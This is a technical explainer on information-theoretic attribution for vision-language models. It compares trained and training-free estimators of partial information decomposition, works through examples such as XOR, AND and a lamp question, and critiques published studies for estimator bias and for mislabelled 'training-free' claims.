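# Training-free and trained estimators for information-based attribution, and the biases of each

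## What an information-based attribution measures

An information-based attribution is a figure, in bits, for how much of a model's output, or of the correct answer to its task, comes from each of its inputs, layers or modalities. (A modality is a kind of input, such as images or text.)

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which take a picture and a question about it and reply in text. Such a model can answer correctly without using the picture. For example, most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a question about a banana's colour can usually be answered without the photograph. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer came from the image or the text. To investigate this, a researcher can freeze the model's weights, run it on a few thousand image-question pairs, and record for each pair the activations (internal vectors) at the image positions, the activations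 at the question positions, and an answer. The researcher then calculates the attribution from these records.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, find that evidence available only from the image and question together stays under 15% of the total at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, study 26 models, including LLaVA-1.5, and classify two of their four benchmarks as driven by this joint evidence. The two studies use different benchmarks, definitions, targets and estimators, any of which could account for the difference in their results.

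### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable, measured in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A yes/no answer has 1 bit of entropy when both options are equally likely, but 0.47 bits when "yes" is right nine times in ten. An answer with four equally likely options has 2 bits.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

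$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each outcome when we assume $q$ but $p$ is true. Assuming an even split when the real odds are nine to one takes 0.53 extra bits, while assuming nine to one when the split is even takes 0.74. Because swapping the two distributions changes the value, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

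Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose the right answer is "yes" half the time, and one feature of the image agrees with it in nine cases out of ten. Seeing the feature reduces uncertainty about the answer from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the feature carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. This equals the KL figure above because mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets out this relationship and lists useful properties of mutual information: it is symmetric, an invertible re-encoding leaves it unchanged, and further processing of $X$ can never increase it (the data-processing inequality).

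$I(X;Y)$ also has an upper limit of $H(Y)$, because a feature cannot remove more uncertainty than there was. For a four-option question, $H(Y)$ is at most 2 bits. The components that Wu and colleagues report for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B add up to about 22 bits on average, and a discrete answer would need more than four million equally likely values to have that much entropy. They describe their aim as a stable "information-structural proxy" rather than an exact decomposition, so their numbers have to be read as a proxy.

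Conditional mutual information, $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2) = H(Y\mid X_2) - H(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$, measures how much information $X_1$ adds about $Y$ once $X_2$ is known. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both exact copies of a one-bit answer $Y$, $X_1$ provides 1 bit on its own and 0 bits given $X_2$. Conditioning can also increase the information $X_1$ provides, which is less intuitive and matters more here.

### Splitting the information between two sources

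Suppose a lamp is on in half of a set of pictures and off in the rest. Each picture $X_1$ is paired with a question $X_2$, either "Is the lamp on?" or "Is the lamp off?", chosen with equal probability and independently of the picture. Neither the picture nor the question alone gives any information about whether the answer $Y$ is yes, but together they determine it. In bits, $I(X_1;Y)=0$, $I(X_2;Y)=0$ and $I(X_1,X_2;Y)=1$. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and any attribution that scores image and text separately will give each of them zero.

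Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, makes room for such cases. It splits the information two sources carry about a target into redundancy $R$ (either source would do), unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ (only that source has it) and synergy $S$ (it takes both):

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R+U_1+U_2+S,\qquad I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2$$

These equations determine the decomposition for XOR. Each source alone provides 0 bits about the target, and no part can be negative, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

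The mutual informations between two inputs and an output usually don't determine how much of the information is redundant, unique to each input, or synergistic, because they give three equations for four unknowns. For example, let $Y$ be the AND of two independent fair bits. Each input alone carries 0.311 bits of information about $Y$, and the pair carries 0.811. The redundancy $R$ could then be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and the synergy would be $0.189 + R$. Determining $R$ requires an additional definition, and *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) notes that there is no general agreement on which one to use.

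The choice most of this literature makes comes from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*. Their starting point is that unique information must be good for something. Imagine an agent who picks an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and on $Y$. Source $X_1$ has unique information relative to $X_2$ if there is at least one such game in which an agent who sees $X_1$ can earn more on average than an agent who sees $X_2$. Whether such a game exists depends on how each source relates to $Y$ separately, never on how the sources relate to each other. So they hold the two source-target relations fixed and let everything else vary. Write $\Delta_p$ for the set of all joint distributions $q$ that agree with the real one, $p$, on the pair $(X_1,Y)$ and on the pair $(X_2,Y)$. Unique information $U_1$ is then the smallest value that the conditional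 mutual information between $X_1$ and $Y$ given $X_2$ takes anywhere in this set, and likewise for $U_2$ with the sources swapped. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, who brought the definition to multimodal machine learning, write a separate optimisation over $\Delta_p$ for each kind of part. Bertschinger and colleagues prove these problems equivalent, so a single number is enough, the least that the two sources together can tell about $Y$ under any member of the set:

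$$I^* = \min_{q\in\Delta_p} I_q(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

Synergy is whatever the real distribution holds beyond that minimum, and the three equations above supply the rest:

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I^*,\qquad R = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I^*$$
$$U_1 = I^* - I(X_2;Y),\qquad U_2 = I^* - I(X_1;Y)$$

For XOR, every combination of one input and the output has probability 1/4, as it does for three independent fair coins. The coins' distribution therefore belongs to $\Delta_p$, and under it the sources carry no information about $Y$. So $I^*$ is 0 and $S = 1-0 = 1$. For AND, the two inputs relate to the output in the same way, so neither agent can do better than the other and unique information is zero.

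| Target | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two fair bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND of two fair bits | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One bit, both sources copy it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent bits, one per source | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Intuition is a poor guide to these values. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formulas but says of AND that "some unique information is present" because a single 0 among the inputs determines the output. A 0 in either input determines it equally well, so this isn't evidence that either input has unique information.

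Other definitions give different values for the same data. Under $I_{\min}$, Williams and Beer's original redundancy measure, the last row of the table has 1 bit of redundancy, although the two sources are independent and describe different things. Bertschinger and colleagues count this among the measure's serious flaws. Wu and colleagues use $I_{\min}$ and Xiu and colleagues use the formulas above, so their redundancy values are not comparable.

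The Bertschinger definition does not extend to three sources within the Williams-Beer scheme, which is a problem for models that take video, audio and text. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid this by conditioning on the text and decomposing only the information that video and audio add.

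The attribution also depends on how the data is divided into sources. Liang and colleagues describe the same points in the plane first by horizontal and vertical position, then by distance and angle. The total information about the label stays the same, but the redundancy falls to zero in the second description. This problem is serious in the deep layers of a network, where attention has already copied content from image positions to text positions. Wu and colleagues interpret their high language-unique share in late layers as visual evidence that has moved into the language stream. If they are right, an answer that came from the picture can still have a large "language" score.

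### Information about what?

Every formula above contains a $Y$, and published scores put different things there.

An attribution can measure information about the true label or about the model's own output. Wu and colleagues use the task label, as do Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *GeoPID*. *GeoPID* looks for answer-related information along directions of activation space that image and text share, or that only one of them occupies. It defines synergy differently from $S$ above, as a difference between matched and mismatched image-text pairs, which can be negative. Xiu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues use the model's predicted probabilities, and Amit and colleagues use its output embeddings, so these methods count a confident wrong answer as much as a right one.

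The lamp example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model ignores the picture and always replies yes to "Is the lamp on?" and no to "Is the lamp off?". Its output depends only on the question, so the inputs carry 1 bit about the output, all of it unique to the text. If the model's activations still record the state of the lamp and the wording of the question, they carry 1 bit about the true label, all of it synergy. A researcher who used the label as the target would report complete fusion in a model that does not combine the picture and the question at all. That synergy comes from the task and is already present in the input embeddings, before the first layer. By the data-processing inequality, no later layer can increase the total information about the label.

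Neither target shows what the model causally uses. Suppose the image and the question each determine the answer, but the model uses only the question. The image and the output then share a full bit of information, which PID counts as redundancy, even though swapping the image would not change the output. Detecting this requires running the model with the image swapped.

Most of these groups do intervene. Xiu and colleagues remove the image and record the fall in accuracy. Fang and colleagues shuffle the video or the audio across samples, so that each stream keeps its statistics but no longer matches the question. Wu and colleagues block attention between image and question positions and then recompute the decomposition, so the estimator under test also produces the test result. Kim and colleagues amplify the vision-unique directions, and accuracy rises. This is good evidence that those directions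 can change the answer, but weaker evidence that the unmodified model was relying on them.

One measure of how well scores track use is the correlation between a modality's unique information, computed on model predictions, and the performance lost when that modality is missing. Liang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8. High unique information went with large losses, but some modalities with almost no unique information also caused large losses when missing. Among those modalities, the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) and not with redundancy (0.01). This is expected from the definitions, because removing a source also removes its synergy with the other source, while redundant information is still available from the other source.

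### Two meanings of "no retraining"

Papers in this area advertise that their method needs no retraining. This can mean either that the studied model's weights stay fixed or that nothing is trained at all, including the estimator. A method that trains an estimator but leaves the model's weights fixed meets only the first definition.

From here on, a training-free estimator is one that trains no neural network at all. By that definition, the pipelines of Xiu and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues are both trained, because they use BATCH, an estimator from Liang and colleagues that fits neural networks to the data. Xiu and colleagues write that their pipeline "requires no architectural changes or retraining", which is true of the vision-language models, but they split each benchmark three to one to train BATCH's networks on one part and estimate the values on the other (3,246 and 1,083 samples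 on MMBench). Fang and colleagues call their pipeline "training-free", although they describe BATCH as learning the coupling between the sources.

| Work | Target | Neural network trained to measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | True label; separately, model prediction | Yes with BATCH; no with their convex solver |
| Amit and colleagues | Clustered output embeddings | No |
| Xiu and colleagues | Model's predicted probabilities | Yes |
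| Wu and colleagues | Task label | Yes, a normalizing flow |
| Fang and colleagues | Model's predicted probabilities | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer label | No |

The distinction between training-free and trained estimators is not perfectly sharp, because clustering also fits cluster centres to data. Training-free methods also require choices. Amit and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but the user still has to pick the number of clusters. Kim and colleagues keep 64 principal directions per modality and treat a pair of directions as shared when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.7.

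### Inductive bias, statistical bias and contamination

These choices are an estimator's inductive bias, the assumptions that determine which answer it gives when the finite data allow several. Every estimator must have one, because a few thousand samples of a vector with thousands of entries are compatible with a wide range of information values. An inductive bias is helpful when its assumptions suit the data.

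Statistical bias is the difference between an estimator's average answer and the true value. For example, two independent fair coins have 0 bits of mutual information. Suppose we toss both coins together twice and estimate their mutual information from the observed frequencies. A quarter of the time, each coin shows one head and one tail, so the coins look perfectly linked and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise, the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.25 bits, so the bias is 0.25 bits. The bias shrinks with more tosses.

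Sometimes more data do not help. A logistic regression, which can only weight its inputs and add them, fits the two XOR bits best by predicting 50% every time, so at any sample size it credits them with 0 of the 1 bit they hold. Whether an estimator is biased depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate. The inductive bias here produces a permanent statistical bias if that quantity is all the information the inputs hold. It produces none if the quantity is usable information, the information that a stated family of predictors can extract, because 0 is correct for predictors of this form.

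Contamination is the part of an attribution score that comes from the estimator rather than the representation. Liang and colleagues built a synthetic dataset whose label depends only on content common to both sources, so all the information about the label, which they estimate at 0.58 bits, is redundant. Their convex solver returned 0.16 bits of redundancy and 0.05 bits of synergy. The solver underestimated the redundancy, but the synergy is contamination, because the rule that generated the labels contains none.

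On a real model there is no such rule to check against. Xiu and colleagues restrict their study to multiple-choice questions because clustering free-form answers, or training an extra network to sort them, would make it unclear whether a score reflects the model or the added mapping. This precaution covers only the answers. Trained networks still stand between the sources' activations and the score, and a flexible enough network can combine two bits that the studied model stored separately and never brought together.

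## How training-free estimators work and what they assume

Leaving out the neural network does not fully remove this problem. In the lamp example, a plain count table of pictures, questions and true answers also gives a full bit of synergy. The advantage of a training-free estimator is that readers can check its assumptions, because they are in a few formulas and settings.

### From embeddings to a count table

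Amit and colleagues use the most direct of these methods. They run a frozen vision-language model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and collect text embeddings $X_1$, image embeddings $X_2$ and output embeddings $Y$. They then divide each set into a fixed number of clusters using k-means, which repeatedly assigns every vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its cluster. Each sample is then represented by three cluster numbers, such as text cluster 7, image cluster 3 and output cluster 12. The frequency of each combination across the samples is an estimate of the joint distribution $p(x_1,x_2,y)$.

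Summing this table over the image clusters leaves a text-output table, $p(x_1,y)$, and summing over the text clusters leaves an image-output table, $p(x_2,y)$. These two smaller tables define $\Delta_p$, and the remaining task is to find $I^*$, the least information about $Y$ under any distribution in that set. Every member has the same entropy for $Y$, so minimising the information means maximising the entropy that remains in $Y$ once both sources are known. Liang and colleagues rewrite that entropy as a KL divergence, where $k$ is the number of output clusters:

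$$H_q(Y\mid X_1,X_2) = \log k - D(q\,\|\,\tilde q),\qquad \tilde q(x_1,x_2,y)=\frac{q(x_1,x_2)}{k}$$

The distribution $\tilde q$ pairs the sources exactly as $q$ does but makes every output equally likely for each pair. The problem is then to find the member of $\Delta_p$ that is closest to its own evened-out version. (The formula that Liang and colleagues print for CVX, their convex solver, maximises the divergence. The entropy problem they start from requires the minimum.)

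CVX passes this problem to general-purpose optimisation software. Amit and colleagues instead alternate between two simple updates:

1. Start with $q(x_1,x_2,y) = p(x_1,y)\,p(x_2,y)/p(y)$, which makes the two sources independent of each other once the output is known.
2. Compute $\tilde q$ by summing $q$ over the outputs and dividing by $k$.
3. For each output cluster, take the matching slice of $\tilde q$, a table with one row per text cluster and one column per image cluster. Rescale its rows so that they add up to $p(x_1,y)$, then its columns so that they add up to $p(x_2,y)$, and repeat until both fit. The result is the new $q$.
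4. Go back to step 2, and stop after 50 rounds or once a round barely changes the divergence.

Step 3 is Sinkhorn's algorithm, also known as the iterative proportional fitting procedure (IPFP). It multiplies each row by a factor $u_y(x_1)$ and each column by a factor $v_y(x_2)$. Some of these factors become extremely small, so the program stores their logarithms:

$$\log u_y(x_1) \leftarrow \log p(x_1,y) - \log\sum_{x_2}\exp\big(\log\tilde q(x_1,x_2,y)+\log v_y(x_2)\big)$$

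The update for $v_y$ has the same form with the sources swapped. Once $q$ converges, the formulas in the previous section give the redundancy, the unique information from each source, and the synergy.

This procedure is appealing because it is fast. With $m$ text clusters, $n$ image clusters and $k$ output clusters, one round takes $O(Smnk)$ operations, where $S$ is the number of rescalings (at most 100), not synergy. Amit and colleagues put the worst case for CVX at $O((mnk)^3)$ per iteration, because an interior-point solver has to factorise matrices that involve the whole table. With 20 clusters per variable, the table has 8,000 cells, so one round takes up to roughly 800,000 operations and one CVX iteration up to roughly 500 billion.

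The real gap is probably smaller. Liang and colleagues report that CVX can handle around 100 values per variable, or a million cells, where the bound would imply $10^{18}$ operations per iteration. One of their solvers, SCS, also works by operator splitting, so a bound for interior-point methods doesn't apply to it. Both programs minimise the same function over the same set, so the faster one gives the same answer sooner, including any error already in the count table.

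### AND by hand

The AND function is small enough to solve on paper. With the output written last, $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ each have probability 1/4.

A distribution $q$ in $\Delta_p$ has to preserve how each bit relates to $Y$. Neither bit is ever 0 when $Y=1$, so $q(1,1,1)$ stays at 1/4. When $Y=0$, each bit is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. These totals leave one free number, $t=q(1,1,0)$:

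| Slice $Y=0$ | $X_2=0$ | $X_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1=0$ | $1/4+t$ | $1/4-t$ |
| $X_1=1$ | $1/4-t$ | $t$ |

No cell can be negative, so $t$ lies between 0 (its value under the real distribution) and 1/4. Only the input pair $(1,1)$ can leave $Y$ uncertain. This pair has total probability $1/4+t$, of which 1/4 belongs to $Y=1$. Raising $t$ makes the pair more common and its outcome less certain, so the remaining entropy grows until $t=1/4$. The pair then occurs half the time, and $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it does, so $H_q(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$ is 0.5 bits.

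$H(Y)$ is 0.811 bits, so $I^* = 0.811-0.5 = 0.311$ bits. Synergy is $0.811-0.311=0.5$ bits, redundancy is $0.311+0.311-0.311=0.311$ bits, and each unique part is $0.311-0.311=0$ bits.

At the optimum the two inputs are always equal. They relate to $Y$ in the same way, so one can be an exact copy of the other without changing either small table. The same copying works for any two sources that relate identically to the target, and it always makes both unique parts zero.

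The alternating updates approach this solution gradually from $t=1/12$, where the implied synergy is 0.27 bits. The next three rounds move $t$ to 0.136, 0.171 and 0.194, and the synergy to 0.36, 0.41 and 0.44 bits. Each later round removes about 30% of the remaining distance to $t=1/4$. Fifty rounds are therefore more than enough here, but stopping after three would understate the synergy by an eighth.

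### Is the optimum unique?

Amit and colleagues state as a theorem that the problem has exactly one solution and that their updates reach it from any starting point. XOR is a counterexample. Each input bit must be independent of the output, so in the table for each output value, every row and column sums to 1/4. This leaves one free number per table: $a=q(0,0,0)=q(1,1,0)$ and $b=q(0,0,1)=q(1,1,1)$. The real distribution has $a=1/4$ and $b=0$. When $a=b$, both outputs are equally likely for every pair of inputs, and the entropy of the output given the inputs reaches its maximum of 1 bit. Every distribution with $a=b$ is therefore a solution.

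Infinitely many distributions are therefore equally optimal. With $a=b=1/8$, the three variables are independent coin flips. With $a=b=1/4$, the two inputs are always equal and the output is an independent coin flip. Updates that start at either of these distributions stay there.

The proof wrongly holds $\tilde q$ fixed, which makes the divergence strictly convex in $q$ and gives it a single minimizer. In the full problem $\tilde q$ changes with $q$, and more than one $q$ can reach the minimum. The four parts depend only on the minimum value, so they are the same whichever optimum is found. For XOR, every optimum has $I^*=0$ and gives 1 bit of synergy and zero for the other three parts. However, the fitted $q$ itself shouldn't be interpreted, for example as a map of which text clusters share content with which image clusters.

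### A score from two of the four parts

Amit and colleagues reduce the decomposition to one percentage per modality:

$$C_i = \frac{U_i}{U_1+U_2}$$

The score is each modality's share of the total unique information, so it leaves out redundancy and synergy. A model with 1 bit of unique information from each modality and no synergy scores 50/50, and so does a model with 0.01 bits of unique information from each and 2 bits of synergy. For AND, XOR and two identical copies, both unique parts are zero, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined.

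Even when the true unique information is zero, the computed value rarely is, because the updates stop at a tolerance, the program replaces empty cells with a small positive number, and K-means draws slightly different boundaries for the two sources. If both true values are zero, the score is a ratio of two small errors, which tend to be similar in size when the sources are interchangeable. This affects the checks that Amit and colleagues ran on $Y=X_1+X_2$ and $Y=X_1\times X_2$ with independent Gaussian inputs. Both sources relate to $Y$ in the same way, so the true unique information is zero for each, and the reported split of about 50/50 cannot confirm that the score works.

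In one published example, for the question "Who is wearing the dress?", Amit and colleagues list 0.277 bits of unique information from the text and 0.857 from the image. The formula gives the text a share of 0.24, but the value printed for $C_1$ is 0.567. They call the printed values "model confidence scores", so they may be using the same symbol for a different quantity. It is also unclear what it means to decompose a single image-question pair. Information is a property of a distribution, so a table for one pair would have to count something else, perhaps token positions, and they don't specify what.

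### What the size of the table does

All of this takes the count table as correct. With limited data, counts show dependence even where there is none, as with the two coins tossed twice. The usual first-order formula for the upward bias, when $A$ and $B$ are unrelated and take $|A|$ and $|B|$ values, is

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(|A|-1)(|B|-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

for $N$ samples. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.) It follows from the fact that an entropy estimated from counts is too low by about one less than the number of cells, divided by $2N$. The joint table has far more cells than its margins, so its entropy is the most underestimated, and the mutual information comes out too high.

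The pair of sources acts as one variable with $m\times n$ values, which makes the problem much worse for synergy than for any single source. Amit and colleagues state neither their number of clusters nor their number of samples. As an illustration, the formula gives the following for 1,000 samples:

| Clusters per variable | Cells in the full table | Bias, one source (nats) | Bias, both sources (nats) | Largest possible value (nats) |
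|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The figure of 3.8 nats is impossible because no source can carry more than $\ln 20 = 3.0$ nats about a variable with 20 values. The formula assumes many samples per cell, but this case has eight cells per sample, so the expansion is not valid.

The bias can be calculated for three unrelated variables that are uniform over 20 clusters. Each pair of text and image clusters then occurs 2.5 times on average, which is too few samples to show that 20 outputs are equally likely. The average estimate of the pair's information from the table is about 1.9 nats (2.8 bits), although the true value is zero. Since $I^*$ can't exceed the sum of the two single-source estimates, which is about 0.4 nats, at least 1.5 of the 1.9 nats are assigned to synergy. A researcher unaware of this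 bias would conclude that the model depends heavily on combining its inputs.

Real datasets can contain a lot of synergy too, so a large value doesn't prove undersampling. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, CVX assigns 4.92 of 6.58 bits to synergy. Liang and colleagues expected this because the dataset pairs the same question with different images, so that the answer depends on both. Human annotators also rated synergy highest. Still, a sparse table would produce the same pattern. A simple check is to shuffle the outputs across samples and run the estimator again. Shuffling destroys any real relation between inputs and outputs, so any information the estimator still reports is bias. Amit and colleagues do not report such a check.

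Their score avoids the worst of the inflation because it leaves out synergy. The unique parts, $U_1$ and $U_2$, come from the two smaller tables, which are also biased. With equal cluster counts, the bias is about the same for both modalities, which pulls the score towards 50/50. In one of their tests, replacing the question with Lorem Ipsum filler lowered the text's share only from 57.4% to 52.3%. This bias may be part of the reason, although image content that attention has copied into the text positions could also contribute.

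Liang and colleagues recommend that the number of bins grow more slowly than the number of samples, and cite a rule that sets it to the cube root of the sample count. The rule is reasonable for a histogram of one variable, but if all three variables follow it, the full table has as many cells as there are samples, and the first-order bias for the pair stays near half a nat however much data one collects. Their experiment with Gaussian clusters avoids this problem because it used a million samples and 50 bins for each source but only two labels, so the formula gives a bias of about 0.001 nats.

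Clustering also causes an error in the opposite direction. A cluster number is a function of the vector it replaces, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot carry more information about the output than the vector. In the same Gaussian experiment, Liang and colleagues recover 0.65 of the 0.69 nats that the inputs carry about a noiseless label, and attribute the loss to bins that straddle the boundary between the classes. Losses in real embeddings can be much larger, because K-means groups vectors mainly by the features that vary most. If the lamp pictures differ mainly in which room they show, the clusters will group them by room and lose the bit about the lamp, along with all the synergy.

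The two errors don't cancel reliably. More clusters preserve more of the vector but leave fewer samples per cell, and no number of clusters makes both errors small when data are scarce.

### Nearest neighbours and kernels

One way to avoid clusters is to measure distances between samples. The standard nearest-neighbour estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004, takes each sample in turn and finds the distance $\epsilon$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, counting two samples as close only if they are close in both $X$ and $Y$. It then counts how many samples lie within $\epsilon$ in $X$ alone ($n_x$) and in $Y$ alone ($n_y$):

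$$\hat I(X;Y) = \psi(k)+\psi(N)-\big\langle\psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over samples, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. If $X$ and $Y$ are strongly related, samples that are close in one are usually close in the other, so $n_x$ and $n_y$ stay small and the estimate is high.

This method assumes that the probability density is roughly constant across each neighbourhood. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a thousand samples are all far apart, so even the third-nearest neighbour may lie in a quite different region. The formula also has a maximum value, about 6 nats with $k=3$ and 1,000 samples, because $n_x+1$ and $n_y+1$ are never below $k$.

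Decomposing the information poses a further difficulty for nearest-neighbour methods, because $I^*$ belongs to a distribution that nobody has sampled from, so there are no neighbours to count. Liang and colleagues therefore reject these methods as ill-suited to approximating the optimal $q$.

Kernel methods replace the count of neighbours with a similarity between every pair of samples. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how close two samples must be to count as similar. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) collects the similarities for $X$ in a matrix $K$ and those for $Y$ in a matrix $L$, and measures whether samples that are similar in one are also similar in the other:

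$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix that subtracts row and column means. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent. But it isn't measured in bits and doesn't separate dependence into redundant and synergistic parts. Its value also depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is tiny, every sample resembles only itself and HSIC depends on the labels alone, and when $\sigma$ is huge, all samples look the same and HSIC goes to zero.

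Matrix-based Rényi entropy gives a kernel measure on a logarithmic scale. It takes a similarity matrix, scales it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes $-\log\operatorname{tr}(\hat K^2)$. Kim and colleagues use it in GeoPID with the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors as the similarity. For a discrete label, the resulting mutual information simplifies to

$$I_2(Z;Y) = \log\frac{\sum_{y_i=y_j}K_{ij}^2\,\big/\,\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}{\sum_c n_c^2\,/\,N^2}$$

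where $n_c$ is the number of samples with label $c$. The numerator is the share of all squared similarity that falls between samples with the same label, and the denominator is the share of pairs that have the same label. The measure therefore asks how much more alike same-label samples are than chance would make them. It needs no density estimate, and no eigenvalues either.

$I_2$ differs from Shannon information even in simple cases. Suppose a model stores "yes" as a vector $v$ and "no" as $-v$. Every squared cosine is then 1, so $I_2$ is zero, although a linear probe could recover the answer without error.

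$I_2$ also violates the data-processing inequality. Suppose that "yes" is stored as $(10,1,0)$ and "no" as $(10,0,1)$, and that the two answers are equally common. The large shared coordinate makes the two vectors very similar, so $I_2$ is only 0.01 nats. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $I_2$ rises to 0.69 nats, or one bit.

### Gaussian formulas

If the sources and target are jointly Gaussian, their covariances determine every information quantity. For two scalar variables with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) extends this to the Bertschinger definition, for use on recordings from several brain regions.

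They write each source as a linear signal plus noise, $X_i = H_iY+N_i$, after rescaling so that $Y$ and the noise within each source have unit covariance. Fixing how each source relates to $Y$ fixes $H_1$ and $H_2$. The only freedom left is how the noise in one source correlates with the noise in the other, and so

$$I^* = \min_{\Sigma}\ \tfrac12\log\det\big(I+H^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}H\big)$$

where $H$ stacks $H_1$ on $H_2$, $I$ inside the determinant is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma$ is the joint noise covariance, of which only the block linking the two sources can vary.

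The function to be minimised has a closed form but its minimum generally does not, so Venkatesh and colleagues find the minimum by gradient descent. After each step, they set any negative eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ to zero and rescale, so that $\Sigma$ remains a valid covariance matrix. The number of unknowns is the product of the two sources' dimensions, whereas the size of a table over all joint states grows exponentially with dimension.

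The decomposition has a fully closed form when the target is a single number. Redundancy is then the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$, a rule known as minimum mutual information. Suppose $X_1$ is $Y$ plus noise of equal variance, and $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$ but has a correlation of 0.9 with that noise. $X_1$ alone carries 0.5 bits and $X_2$ carries none, but together they carry 1.32 bits, because $X_2$ helps subtract the noise from $X_1$. Redundancy is therefore zero, which leaves 0.5 bits unique to $X_1$ and 0.82 bits of synergy.

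This rule always leaves at least one source with no unique information, so it is unsuitable for targets with several components. If $X_1$ describes one half of the target and $X_2$ describes an unrelated half equally well, the rule classifies all the information each source has about the target as redundant. Venkatesh and colleagues built examples of this kind from independent pieces with known answers, and their estimator matched those answers where the simple rule failed.

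Estimators that search only Gaussian members of $\Delta_p$ give bounds on the Bertschinger quantities. The minimum over this smaller set can't be lower than the minimum over all of $\Delta_p$, so unique information may be too high, and redundancy and synergy too low. The values would be exact if the best $q$ is Gaussian whenever the data are, which has been conjectured but not proved.

For model activations, the Gaussian assumption is the more serious concern. In XOR, the two inputs and the output are pairwise uncorrelated. A Gaussian with these covariances has three independent variables, so the method returns 0 of the 1 bit of synergy, however much data is used. It can detect only the kind of synergy in the noise example, where one source corrects the other linearly. Venkatesh and colleagues also report estimates close to the true values on some non-Gaussian data, but that accuracy can't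 extend to interactions that don't affect the covariances.

The first-order bias of a Gaussian mutual information estimate is the product of the two variables' dimensions divided by $2N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Two unrelated 64-dimensional variables therefore appear to share about 2 nats at 1,000 samples. Venkatesh and colleagues propose what they believe is the first correction for this bias in the four parts. If there are more dimensions than samples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so a researcher has to compress the activations first.

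### Information from directions

Kim and colleagues describe their approach as estimating information from the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent directions it occupies. They do not solve for $q$.

The training-free estimator starts from the 64 main directions of each modality, giving every image-question pair equal weight however many tokens it has. The image directions that lie close enough to the text directions become the shared region of activation space. For the vision-unique region, the estimator removes the 64 text directions from the image tokens and keeps the 32 strongest directions of what is left. It builds the text-unique region the same way, with the two modalities swapped. The synergy region is everything outside the 128 strongest directions of image and text tokens combined. The estimator then projects the activation at the last input token onto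 each region and computes $I_2$ with the answer label.

GeoPID's central assumption is that content shared by the two modalities lies along shared directions. But it derives the directions from the image tokens and the text tokens separately, so randomly re-pairing the stored image and text activations would not change the regions. If the image tokens recorded the lamp's state along one direction and the text tokens recorded it along a perpendicular one, GeoPID would place the same fact in both unique regions. The two modalities can also use the same direction for different facts.

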